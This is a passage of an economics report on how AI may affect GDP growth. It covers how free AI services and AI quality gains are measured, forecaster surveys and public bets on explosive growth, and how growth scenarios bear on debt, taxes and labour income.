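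Riedel then asked which products would be impossible without full automation, even given unlimited time, and could think only of something contrived, such as handmade paintings of the automated economy. Trammell responded by adding a mention of new goods to the title of his post. Riedel still thought the result needed extreme assumptions about tastes or productivity.

Karthik Tadepalli asked whether the new products will need much labour, which is probably the most useful question for a forecaster. Past growth has shifted spending towards services that depend on people and improve slowly. If AI's new products depend mostly on machines, their output could grow quickly and GDP growth need not slow. Trammell accepted this as a prediction but replied that slow-growing products aren't essential to his argument. In another of his models, output of every product eventually becomes unlimited, but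 by then people have moved on to newer products that are still scarce, so GDP grows at a constant rate. Books are a rough real example, since free copies of *The Canterbury Tales* are effectively unlimited but readers spend their money on new books.

The argument shows only that slow GDP growth is possible after full automation, not that it is likely. Trammell himself wrote in 2025 that he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the effect of faster production, and that fast-improving new goods could just as well raise growth further.

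In his 2026 essay, he writes that if machines could make everything, including copies of themselves, a natural central estimate is growth of about a million to ten million times today's rate. He reasons that an octopus can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and that machines could probably do better. But his middle range for the peak runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate, and he gives a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human contact, holds GDP back first. Overall, he thinks growth is about equally likely to peak above or below ten times its current rate. A range that wide suggests that GDP growth is a poor way to describe such an economy.

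### Free AI services and AI at home

The published figures also leave out much of what AI already does, because GDP mostly records things that people pay for, and a free chatbot involves no sale. *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026) estimates what US growth would be if statisticians treated free content as a trade, in which users give their attention or personal data in return for a service. It values the content at what it costs to produce.

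Counting free AI services would change GDP only when households use them. A chatbot used at home is consumption, but if a salesperson uses it to translate a customer's question, it is an input to whatever the firm sells and doesn't count as a final product. Including all free consumer content, from television to chatbots, would have raised real GDP growth by 0.09 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2022, and by 0.22 points between 2022 and 2025. Nakamura and colleagues think AI is the likely reason for the increase. *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity*, a summary by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles GDP, puts the effect on productivity growth at 0.18 points in the later period.

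The estimate assumes that the price of AI content fell by 41 percent a year. The researchers got this figure by averaging a price index for cloud computing, which has been fairly stable, with one for AI software. The AI software index is based on the size of training datasets, which double every eight months, implying a price fall of 65 percent a year. A different measure of AI quality could change the result considerably.

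Another approach is to ask people what AI is worth to them. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,900 US users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each offer, they estimated that the average user would need $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year in benefits that users don't pay for. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* later put the figure at $183 billion for July 2026. Worldwide consumer revenue from these tools was about $14 billion in 2025.

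The total depends heavily on a minority of users who value AI highly. The median user would give up AI for $11.48 a month, and using that amount for everyone would give a total of about $16 billion. The mean is the right basis for a total, but it is more sensitive than the median to how people answer hypothetical questions about large sums. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the total is also biased downward, because 12 percent of users refused even $500 and the calculation caps their valuations at that amount.

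The rise from $116 billion to $183 billion in a year is about 0.2 percent of US GDP. That is close to the correction by Nakamura and colleagues, though the two measure different things. Adding the $183 billion to GDP would be misleading unless economists made the same addition for everything else that is worth more to people than its price, such as coffee or tap water.

People also use AI for unpaid chores. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied web browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. Because households that adopted ChatGPT might differ from others, the researchers predicted adoption from the share of each household's 2021 browsing that was on sites whose functions ChatGPT could later perform. Adopters spent as much time as before on productive activities, such as education and job searches, and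 far more on leisure. The researchers infer that ChatGPT made the productive activities 76 to 176 percent more efficient and that people used the time saved for leisure, which GDP leaves out.

The efficiency gain is estimated from a model of how people divide their time, because nobody observed what the households produced. Leisure browsing is estimated to rise more than fourfold, which seems too large to apply to most users, and the data exclude phones. But the direction is plausible, and something similar may happen at work. According to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), workers take much of the time that AI saves them as leisure on the job, so they are more satisfied but produce no more.

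### Better AI at lower prices

Quality improvements are harder to measure than free use. If an AI service costs the same as last year but does the work better, the price index should fall, so that the same spending counts as more output. Statistical offices make these adjustments cautiously, and even for semiconductors they treat a price fall of 20 to 30 percent a year as exceptional.

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) found that prices fell much faster for AI. It used prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, to track the cheapest model at each level of performance. The price per word fell by about 97 percent a year, but answers got longer, so the effective price fell by about 94 percent. US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, and quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year.

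Very little of the improvement in AI reaches GDP, and this is mostly correct because firms buy most AI services as inputs. Better AI raises GDP only when those firms produce more or better goods for their customers. As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the improvement had passed into final products. The share-times-log formula gives about 2 points for 2025 if one uses AI's average share of GDP over the year, so the upper bound depends on how one averages.

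The true correction is probably far smaller, because Korinek and McKelvey base their quality measure on benchmark scores, and a model that scores much better may be only slightly more useful to someone who wants a polite email. They don't claim that poor measurement of AI noticeably distorts current growth figures. Earlier researchers found some hidden growth from the internet, but not enough to explain the productivity slowdown.

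They expect a larger measurement problem later. Faster chips and free websites helped people do things, so the gains were limited by people's time. If AI replaces workers across much of the economy, its rapid improvement could raise final output much more directly, and statistics that understate the improvement would then understate growth.

### Data centres count before they produce anything

Some AI spending raises GDP without making anyone more productive. GDP includes investment, so a new data centre counts when firms build it, whether or not anybody later uses it. If a $10 billion data centre contains $6 billion of imported chips, statisticians add $10 billion as investment and subtract $6 billion as imports, leaving $4 billion of domestic output. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), Federal Reserve economists estimate that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage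 points to US growth in the first quarter of 2026, and would have added more without imported equipment.

Data centre spending adds to GDP growth only while it is rising. If firms spend $800 billion in each of two years, that spending adds nothing to growth in the second year. Productivity rises only if the finished data centres produce more than the same workers and materials would have produced elsewhere.

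GDP also includes the cost of replacing equipment that has worn out. A country that replaces its chips every few years has higher GDP than one with equally valuable long-lasting buildings, even if people in both consume the same amount. Net domestic product, which subtracts depreciation, would better measure what is left to consume or add to the capital stock. The gap between GDP and net domestic product would be large in any scenario where people invest 40 percent or more of output in machines.

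### When a GDP figure is a fair summary

GDP is a good guide to living standards when comparing countries in the same year, or the same country in a boom and a recession. Trammell accepts this, and also that richer decades have generally been better. But he argues that we can't infer from this which of two possible futures is better, since the two may contain different products.

People in 2030 will mostly buy the kinds of things they buy now, so GDP is a fair summary of scenarios for the next few years, such as the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which growth reaches 5.4 percent. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than 0.3 points a year to growth. Counting the free services that GDP leaves out would add about as much, so poor measurement could hide the whole effect or double it. In scenarios where output rises tenfold or more, the mix of products would change so much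 that the growth rate depends on assumptions about products nobody has invented yet.

The most useful companions to a GDP figure depend on what the reader wants to know.

| Question | Quantity to state beside GDP growth |
|---|---|
| How much better off are people? | Consumption per person and hours worked |
| Who receives the gains? | Labour share and employment |
| How far has AI spread? | Share of work done with AI, and the cost saving per task |
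| How large is the AI sector? | Computing capacity and spending on AI at current prices |
| How much has the physical economy grown? | Energy use, and output of a few named goods such as houses |

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) list public data for several of these rows and group them in the order they expect them to change: AI's abilities and costs first, then investment and adoption, and finally productivity and jobs. If a scenario gives values for the early indicators, people can check it years before GDP could confirm it. Korinek and McKelvey propose separate accounts for the AI sector, which treat it like an island that imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. They estimate that the sector's GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, roughly equal to the revenue of US passenger airlines.

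Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to replace GDP as a measure of living standards. People accept small risks of death for money, for example by taking a dangerous job at higher pay, and the amounts they demand indicate how much they value the rest of their lives. By this measure, the lifetime wellbeing of Americans may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional calculations from consumption suggest that it roughly doubled. But the result is very sensitive to the interest rate: if the right rate is 4 percentage points above the one they use, wellbeing has fallen by more than half since 1940. The method therefore isn't yet reliable enough for stating AI scenarios.

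## How the scenarios compare with forecasts, bets and data

AI growth scenarios don't come with probabilities, but some people have estimated how likely fast growth is. In one large survey, most forecasters expected US growth of about 2.5 percent a year, and not much more than 3 percent even if AI overtakes people at most kinds of work. A smaller group has bet money that output per person will rise by 15 percent within a single year. The economic data so far are compatible with both views.

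### Growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the US public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished it, so those who did may not be typical of their fields. Reweighting the economists by experience and location changed the results very little.

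The survey described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios cover what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, so respondents had to judge how widely people would use it.

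Each respondent forecast average annual US real GDP growth under each scenario and gave an overall forecast. The table shows the median forecasts in percent.

| Group | Period | Overall forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2025–2029 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Economists | 2045–2049 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2025–2029 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
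| AI experts | 2045–2049 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2025–2029 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Superforecasters | 2045–2049 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| US public | 2025–2029 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| US public | 2045–2049 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Weighting their scenario forecasts for 2025–2029 by these probabilities gives GDP growth of 2.5 percent, the same as their overall forecast. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for the same years are lower, at around 2 percent.

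The economists' overall forecast is close to the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which GDP grows an average of 2.3 percent a year from 2024 to the start of 2030. Their forecast for rapid progress is close to the substantial scenario, which averages 3.4 percent, and far below the extreme one, which averages 6.9 percent. Yet AI can do more in the rapid scenario than in the extreme one, where it does no physical work.

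The economists mostly explained this by saying that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. But their median forecast for rapid progress is that generative AI will assist 24 percent of work hours in 2030, not far from the 30 percent of work that people do with AI in the extreme scenario. The larger difference is in how much AI helps. The economists' forecasts for productivity and AI use together imply roughly 50 percent more output per assisted hour, about what field trials have found with existing models, while the extreme scenario assumes 123 percent more. This comparison is rough because it combines median answers to separate questions, but it suggests that the economists expect far more capable AI to save about as much time per task as today's AI does.

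The medians don't show how uncertain individual forecasters were. In the rapid-progress scenario, the typical economist gave a one in ten chance that growth would average 5.5 percent or more in 2025–2029, and the same chance that it would average 1.2 percent or less. For 2045–2049, about a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10 percent or more in the same scenario. No group's median came close to explosive growth. Karger and colleagues think some respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

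### Disagreement when AI progress is the same

In his review of growth forecasts, Cunningham concluded that people disagree more about future AI than about economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the total variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 into four parts.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
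| Economists expecting different growth in the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists giving the scenarios different probabilities | 0.3% |

Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement between people, and the second is about fifty times as large. For example, a quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 7 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Since they expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher under rapid progress, this 13-point difference in probability changes an overall forecast by about 0.13 points. But two economists who both assume rapid progress can easily differ by 1.6 points in their growth forecasts, because a quarter expected growth of 2.9 percent or less and a quarter expected 4.5 percent or more.

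A second panel of experts answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the first panel, but their overall growth forecast was still 2.5 percent. The panels included different people, so this isn't a clean test, but the result fits the same explanation.

The variance calculation probably overstates how much economists disagree about the effects of AI. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios, and about two thirds of the disagreement in the second row comes from that combined group. Much of that disagreement may be about immigration, trade or an ageing population rather than AI. Respondents may also have imagined different technologies when they read "rapid". Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because most of those who departed from the description did so in the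 same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

Cunningham's conclusion could still hold for the wider public debate. He compared estimates that assume anything from the AI of 2023 to the full automation of work, a much wider range than the survey's scenarios cover. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the people with the most extreme expectations of AI.

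### Public claims of 10 percent and more

Cunningham's compendium divides forecasts into those of AI insiders and those of economists and institutions. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), nearly all economists expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points to annual growth, while insiders expect much more, up to 30. Most institutional estimates are far below 3. For example, researchers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that AI would raise productivity growth in Europe by about 0.2 points a year over five years, and a paper for the European Central Bank estimated 0.3 points a year for the euro area over ten.

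The two largest entries in the compendium come from models that assume AI will eventually do nearly all work. In one, by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, AI can do every task within 20 years, growth rises to about 18 percent a year, and wages fall by about 85 percent. Cunningham lists the 18 percent as extra growth, but it is total growth, like the 30 percent from Epoch AI's model.

People who build such models don't necessarily expect the growth rates the models produce. Ege Erdil, lead author of Epoch AI's model, said he does not personally predict that US growth will average 30 percent a year over the next ten years. He expects such growth to take longer, and he points out that the model could be wrong.

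Moll and Imas quote Amodei's claim, which isn't in the compendium, that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. "Could" doesn't specify how likely that is. The typical AI expert in the survey saw only a one in ten chance that growth would average more than 6.5 percent in 2025–2029, even if AI progress is rapid. For 2045–2049, the typical expert saw the same chance of growth above 9.3 percent, which is still below Amodei's range.

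Some forecasts fall between the two groups. The economist Gad Levanon expects US growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). He predicts a second investment boom in products that use the new AI capacity, such as digital tutors, robots and driverless trucks.

### A bet on 15 percent growth in one year

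Moll has bet against explosive growth, on terms agreed in August and set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 against it and Andrew Ho $200,000, so the fast-growth side would win four dollars for each dollar it staked.

The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached at least a year earlier. In a steadily growing economy, this is the same as ordinary twelve-month growth, but a rebound from a recession doesn't count. If output per person fell by 8 percent and then rose by 16 percent within a year, it would be only about 7 percent above its old peak. Only humans count as population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

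At these odds, a bet on fast growth makes money on average if its probability is above 20 percent:

expected gain per dollar staked = 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

where p is the probability of a qualifying quarter. The 20 percent is therefore a price that both sides accepted. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen presumably think the chance is higher, and Moll and Ho think it is lower. The fast-growth side may need to be well above 20 percent for the bet to be worthwhile, because it would receive its money only after a boom that had probably made its members richer anyway. But people also make public bets to draw attention to their views, so the stakes are an imperfect guide to what anyone believes.

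In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP per person grows by about 16 percent in the twelve months to the start of 2030, which would be enough to win the bet four years before its deadline. In the substantial scenario, GDP grows by 5.4 percent in that year, which would be far too little.

The survey's forecasts are harder to compare with the bet because they are five-year averages. Four years of 2.5 percent growth and one of 15 percent would average only 5 percent, which the typical economist considered possible under rapid progress, though unlikely. The economists' overall forecasts suggest that most would side with Moll.

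More people may have joined the bet since August. In November, EconoTimes cited a description by the economist Arnold Kling in which Moll could lose $80,000 or win $20,000, twice his original stake. Kling named the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side and the economist Robin Hanson on the other.

*Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier bet between Ted Sanders and Matthew Barnett, who calculated the effects of automating remote work. Barnett wins if, by 2043, either inflation-adjusted world output or world energy consumption rises more than 30 percent above its previous yearly peak. Because of the energy condition, he could win even if new products kept measured GDP growth low, as in Trammell's examples.

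In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to bring such views together by running a tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. One question was how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. At first the median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert 25 percent. They then read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' was still 25 percent.

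Asterisk also describes a follow-up in which 22 people with opposing views spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's arguments in a way that side accepted. Their forecasts did not converge either. According to Asterisk, the arguments are weak evidence, so people mostly keep the expectations they started with. Growth models can do little to change this, because their results depend on assumptions about automation that the two sides already dispute.

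### How well people have predicted AI

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of AI predictions with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events the leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Todd also underestimated progress himself.

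This is a good reason to give faster AI progress a higher probability than the superforecasters did, but the effect on forecast GDP growth is small. If the economists raised their probability of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent and kept their other views, their growth forecast for 2025–2029 would rise only from 2.5 to about 2.8 percent. Todd's results would change the forecast much more if the economists were also wrong about how rapid progress would affect the economy, but a record of predictions about AI's abilities can't show whether they were.

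The comparison includes one economic measure, the revenue of AI companies. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. This suggests that customers are buying AI faster than forecasters expected, which is relevant to how quickly AI diffuses. But $100 billion is only about 0.3 percent of US GDP, and it includes sales abroad and sales to firms that use AI as an input.

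According to the essay *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, which makes the lack of economic disruption more puzzling. It is less puzzling given how little work people do with AI so far. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI plays a part in about 1.4 percent of US work. If gains per task match those in field trials and the labour share is 60 percent, this would have raised TFP by 0.25 to 0.4 percent in total. That is about 0.1 percentage points a year over the three and a half years from ChatGPT's launch to mid-2026, too little to detect in productivity statistics.

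### Growth and productivity in late 2026

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate in November. Output rose about 1.1 percent in those three months and would grow 4.3 percent if it kept that pace for a year. Quarterly rates vary a lot and include growth from extra hours of work.

Output per hour is closer to what the AI scenarios are meant to predict. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists' median forecast was that labour productivity would grow 2.0 percent a year in 2025–2029 under slow AI progress, 2.5 percent under moderate progress and 3.2 percent under rapid progress. The latest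 figure is closest to the slow scenario, although one year is weak evidence about a five-year average.

In a review, Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also conclude that AI has had only a small effect on total productivity growth so far, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. They find some effect on workers at the start of their careers and in a few narrow occupations. But they expect large and lasting productivity gains eventually, and think most of the change in the labour market is still to come. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the second half of the year.

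AI investment has a much clearer effect on GDP. The IMF estimates that it added half a percentage point to growth in 2025. A more recent estimate, which EconoTimes attributes to Business Today, is 1.39 points for the four quarters to September 2026. Both are well above Goldman Sachs's estimate of 0.1 points, which subtracts imported equipment. Such estimates also differ in the period they cover and what they count as AI investment.

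### Why an investment boom is not a productivity gain

These contributions measure how much of the increase in spending went to AI, not how much slower the economy would have grown without it. Suppose an electrician who used to wire offices starts wiring data centres for the same pay. AI investment rises and office construction falls, but GDP and output per hour stay the same. If she had been unemployed before, GDP would rise, but so would hours worked, so output per hour might not change.

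Some of the extra spending also goes on higher prices, and real GDP leaves that part out. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips. Software prices have risen too, perhaps partly because of new AI features, and together these increases have been large enough to raise overall inflation.

The finished data centres also have to produce a lot just to cover their cost. Suppose firms spend $800 billion on equipment that loses 20 percent of its value each year, and want the 6.5 percent return that investors earn without AI in Korinek and colleagues' model. The equipment would then have to produce about $210 billion of output a year, or 0.7 percent of US GDP, and $160 billion of that would only replace what wears out. If customers want less than $210 billion of output, productivity will gain little.

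### When the data could tell the scenarios apart

Weak productivity growth in 2026 is compatible with both the modest and the extreme scenario because the two have hardly diverged yet. Even in the extreme scenario, GDP grows by an average of only about 2.6 percent a year between 2024 and mid-2026. Growth is faster after that, so data up to September 2026 cover only the first three months in which the paths diverge.

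The scenarios would soon become easier to tell apart. In the extreme scenario, US growth averages about 7.5 percent a year from mid-2026 to the start of 2029, then reaches nearly 17 percent in the final year. If productivity growth is still about 2 percent at the end of 2028, the US economy will almost certainly not reach the extreme scenario's output by 2030. Rapid growth could still come later, and the fast-growth side of Moll's bet would have five more years to win.

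## Using growth scenarios for planning

Governments will have to make some decisions about taxes, pensions and training before the data show which growth scenario the economy is following. Scenarios can help with these decisions even though nobody knows how likely each scenario is. Planners can compare what follows from different assumptions, work out what would have to be true for a growth claim to hold, or check whether a policy works in several scenarios.

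### Comparing outcomes under stated assumptions

Korinek and colleagues built their scenarios to compare the consequences of different assumptions. Comparisons are most useful when only a few assumptions change. In one experiment, they kept AI's reach, diffusion and gain per task as in the substantial scenario, but assumed that AI replaces workers more often and creates no new tasks, that displaced workers take longer to find jobs, and that investors supply less extra capital.

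| Start of 2030 | Substantial scenario | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI use that is automation | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.25 | 0 |
| Elasticity of capital supply | 3 | 1 |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 8.3% | 7.2% |
| Change in total labour income, as a share of no-AI GDP | +0.8% | −4.3% |
| Share of the GDP gain needed to compensate cognitive workers | about 21% | 84% |

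These scenarios have similar GDP figures, but in the variant, restoring cognitive workers' income would use up most of the economy's gains. An official who looked only at GDP would miss this difference.

Korinek and colleagues also ran the model on the public's expectations of AI. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults when AI will be able to do each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how much people will use AI, how much time it saves, how often it will work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new occupation. The researchers ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. In the median result, GDP in 2030 is 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment is 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the GDP results runs from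 3 to 19 percent.

The result depends on how the researchers turned answers about eight tasks into a share of the economy's work. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight by 2030, which the researchers converted to 71 percent of cognitive work. But when cognitive workers were asked about their own jobs, their median answer was only 27 percent of working hours. Using that figure would cut the share of all work that AI affects from 44 to about 17 percent, below the modest scenario's 20 percent. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the public expects substantial change.

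### Working backwards from a growth claim

Suppose someone predicts that AI will add one percentage point a year to TFP growth for ten years, which compounds to a gain of 10.5 percent. In the four-factor formula, the gain equals the share of work done with AI, times the saving on that work, times the labour share. If the labour share is 60 percent, the first two must multiply to 0.105 / 0.6, or about 0.175.

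| Saving per task | Source of the saving | Share of all work done with AI, by the formula | The same, by the exact equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | Acemoglu's input | 65% | 56% |
| 36% | Top of the range from field trials | 49% | 41% |
| 55% | Extreme scenario for 2030 | 32% | 25% |
| 80% | Conversations with Claude | 22% | 15% |

The exact equation comes from the model of Korinek and colleagues, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. It requires less AI use because firms do more of the tasks that get cheaper, and because a cut in costs raises output by a slightly larger percentage (a 10 percent cut raises it by 11 percent).

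At the savings found in field trials, AI would have to play a part in roughly half of all work, weighted by pay, compared with about 1.4 percent in mid-2026. That would be an enormous change, but a conceivable one over ten years. If the substantial scenario's adoption curves continued past 2030, the share would reach about 53 percent by mid-2036, compared with only 18 percent on the modest scenario's curves. Someone who doubts the extra point can therefore say which number they doubt and check it against surveys of AI use well before 2036.

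By the same method, GDP growth of 10 percent a year requires much more. If GDP would grow by 2 percent without AI and the labour share stays at 60 percent, TFP growth must rise by about 4.5 points a year. Over ten years, by the exact equation, AI would have to do or assist with about 60 percent of all work and save 80 percent on each task. A falling labour share would lower the requirement somewhat, because capital would then grow faster. Even so, AI would need to save far more than it does in field trials, or growth would have to come from something the formula leaves out, such as automated research.

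Working backwards can also show that two figures don't match. In June 2026 Rachel Reeves, then the UK's finance minister, quoted an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to UK productivity growth over the next decade, which she said could mean "up to £140 billion" of extra output by 2035 (*Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*). UK GDP is about £3.1 trillion, so £140 billion is a gain of 4.5 percent, or 0.44 points a year over ten years, which is near the bottom of the range. An extra 1.3 points a year would add more than £400 billion. The £140 billion figure could still fit the higher rate if most of the gains came at the end of the decade.

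### Growth and government debt

Faster growth makes public debt easier to carry. Debt stays constant as a share of GDP if

primary surplus = debt × (interest rate − growth rate) / (1 + growth rate)

where the primary surplus is tax revenue minus all spending except interest. Interest adds to the debt, while growth shrinks it relative to the economy. The interest and growth rates must either both include inflation or both exclude it, and here they exclude it.

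US government debt is about 100 percent of GDP and is projected to reach 120 percent by 2036, according to *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), a summary by the Washington budget group CRFB. The table starts from debt of 100 percent of GDP and an illustrative interest rate of 3.5 percent.

| Growth | Interest rate | Primary balance that keeps debt stable |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 3.5% | surplus of 1.5% of GDP |
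| 5.4% | 3.5% | deficit of 1.8% of GDP |
| 5.4% | 6.9% | surplus of 1.4% of GDP |

If growth rises from 2 percent to 5.4 percent, the rate in the final year of the substantial scenario, the government can spend an extra 3.3 percent of GDP, or about $1 trillion a year, without raising the debt ratio. If interest rates rise as much as growth, any extra spending will raise the ratio.

It would disappear gradually, because a government pays the new rate only when it replaces old bonds. Suppose all the debt is in five-year bonds and a fifth of them mature each year. After one year at the new rate, the government could still run a deficit of 1.2 percent of GDP. By the third year it would need a small surplus.

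It is uncertain whether interest rates would rise with growth. *Transformative AI*, Korinek's 2026 speech at the Bank of England, describes two opposing forces. Investment in AI raises the demand for funds and pushes rates up, while workers who fear for their jobs save more and push rates down. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the return on capital rises by only half a percentage point in the substantial scenario, although growth rises by 3.4 points. But the model doesn't link the return to how fast people expect their incomes to grow, and the researchers say that including this link could raise the return substantially. Rates might even rise before growth does, if investors expect a boom.

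History offers little guidance on the gap between the interest rate on government debt and economic growth. *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), by the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, an independent forecaster, shows that the interest rate has exceeded growth by up to half a percentage point on average outside the world wars. But it was as much as 10 points above growth in the early 1930s and more than 10 points below in the mid-1970s.

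Small differences in assumed growth can therefore greatly change official projections. The Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) reports that the White House assumes growth of 3 percent a year, partly because of AI, while others assume 2 percent. Based on this higher growth, tariffs and lower interest rates, the White House projects that the deficit will halve over ten years instead of doubling. One extra percentage point of growth a year for ten years would by itself lower a debt-to-GDP ratio of 120 percent to about 109 percent, before counting any extra tax revenue.

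### What the GDP figure leaves out

The debt calculation assumes that taxes keep pace with GDP. Whether they do depends on who receives the extra income. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP is about a third higher than without AI, but workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would without it.

| Start of 2030, compared with the no-AI path | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
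|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, so total labour income stays about the same even though GDP rises. Unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 17.9 percent. Electricians and nursing assistants do well because the economy is richer and their work is still in demand.

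A payroll tax, which takes a percentage of wages, would raise about as many dollars as it would without AI, but a smaller share of GDP, for example 4.5 percent instead of 6 percent. The share could fall less in the United States, where the Social Security tax applies only up to an annual earnings limit and income would move from highly paid workers to others. Three times as many people would be unemployed.

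Korinek and colleagues estimate that keeping cognitive workers' total income at what it would be without AI would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. Funding the transfer from wages would take 19 percent of all workers' earnings, on top of existing taxes. Funding it from capital income would take 16 percent of that income, or a little over a third of its increase. They note that no government has made transfers of this size in response to technological change.

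The split of the damage between unemployment and low pay is even less certain than its size. For the same AI capabilities, if wages in cognitive jobs adjusted immediately, they would fall 42 percent below the no-AI path, but overall unemployment would be only 3.1 percent. If wages adjusted very slowly, pay would hardly suffer but unemployment would reach 15.2 percent. The first case calls for wage support and the second for unemployment insurance.

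The model probably understates the harm to individuals. In the model, a displaced worker who finds a job in another occupation immediately earns the same as everyone else there, but studies of real displaced workers find losses of 10 to 20 percent.

### Testing a policy against several futures

In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an NBER research summary, Korinek proposes using scenarios to stress-test institutions. Policymakers would look for strategies that work reasonably well in all of the scenarios and leave room to adapt, rather than relying on one prediction.

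For example, a government could fund its social insurance with a 10 percent tax on wages or with a 6 percent tax on all income, including profits. Without AI, both raise 6 percent of GDP. The figures below apply these rates to Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, assuming the taxes don't change anyone's behaviour.

| Revenue in 2030, as a share of no-AI GDP | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
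| 10% tax on wages | 6.0% | 6.1% | 6.0% |
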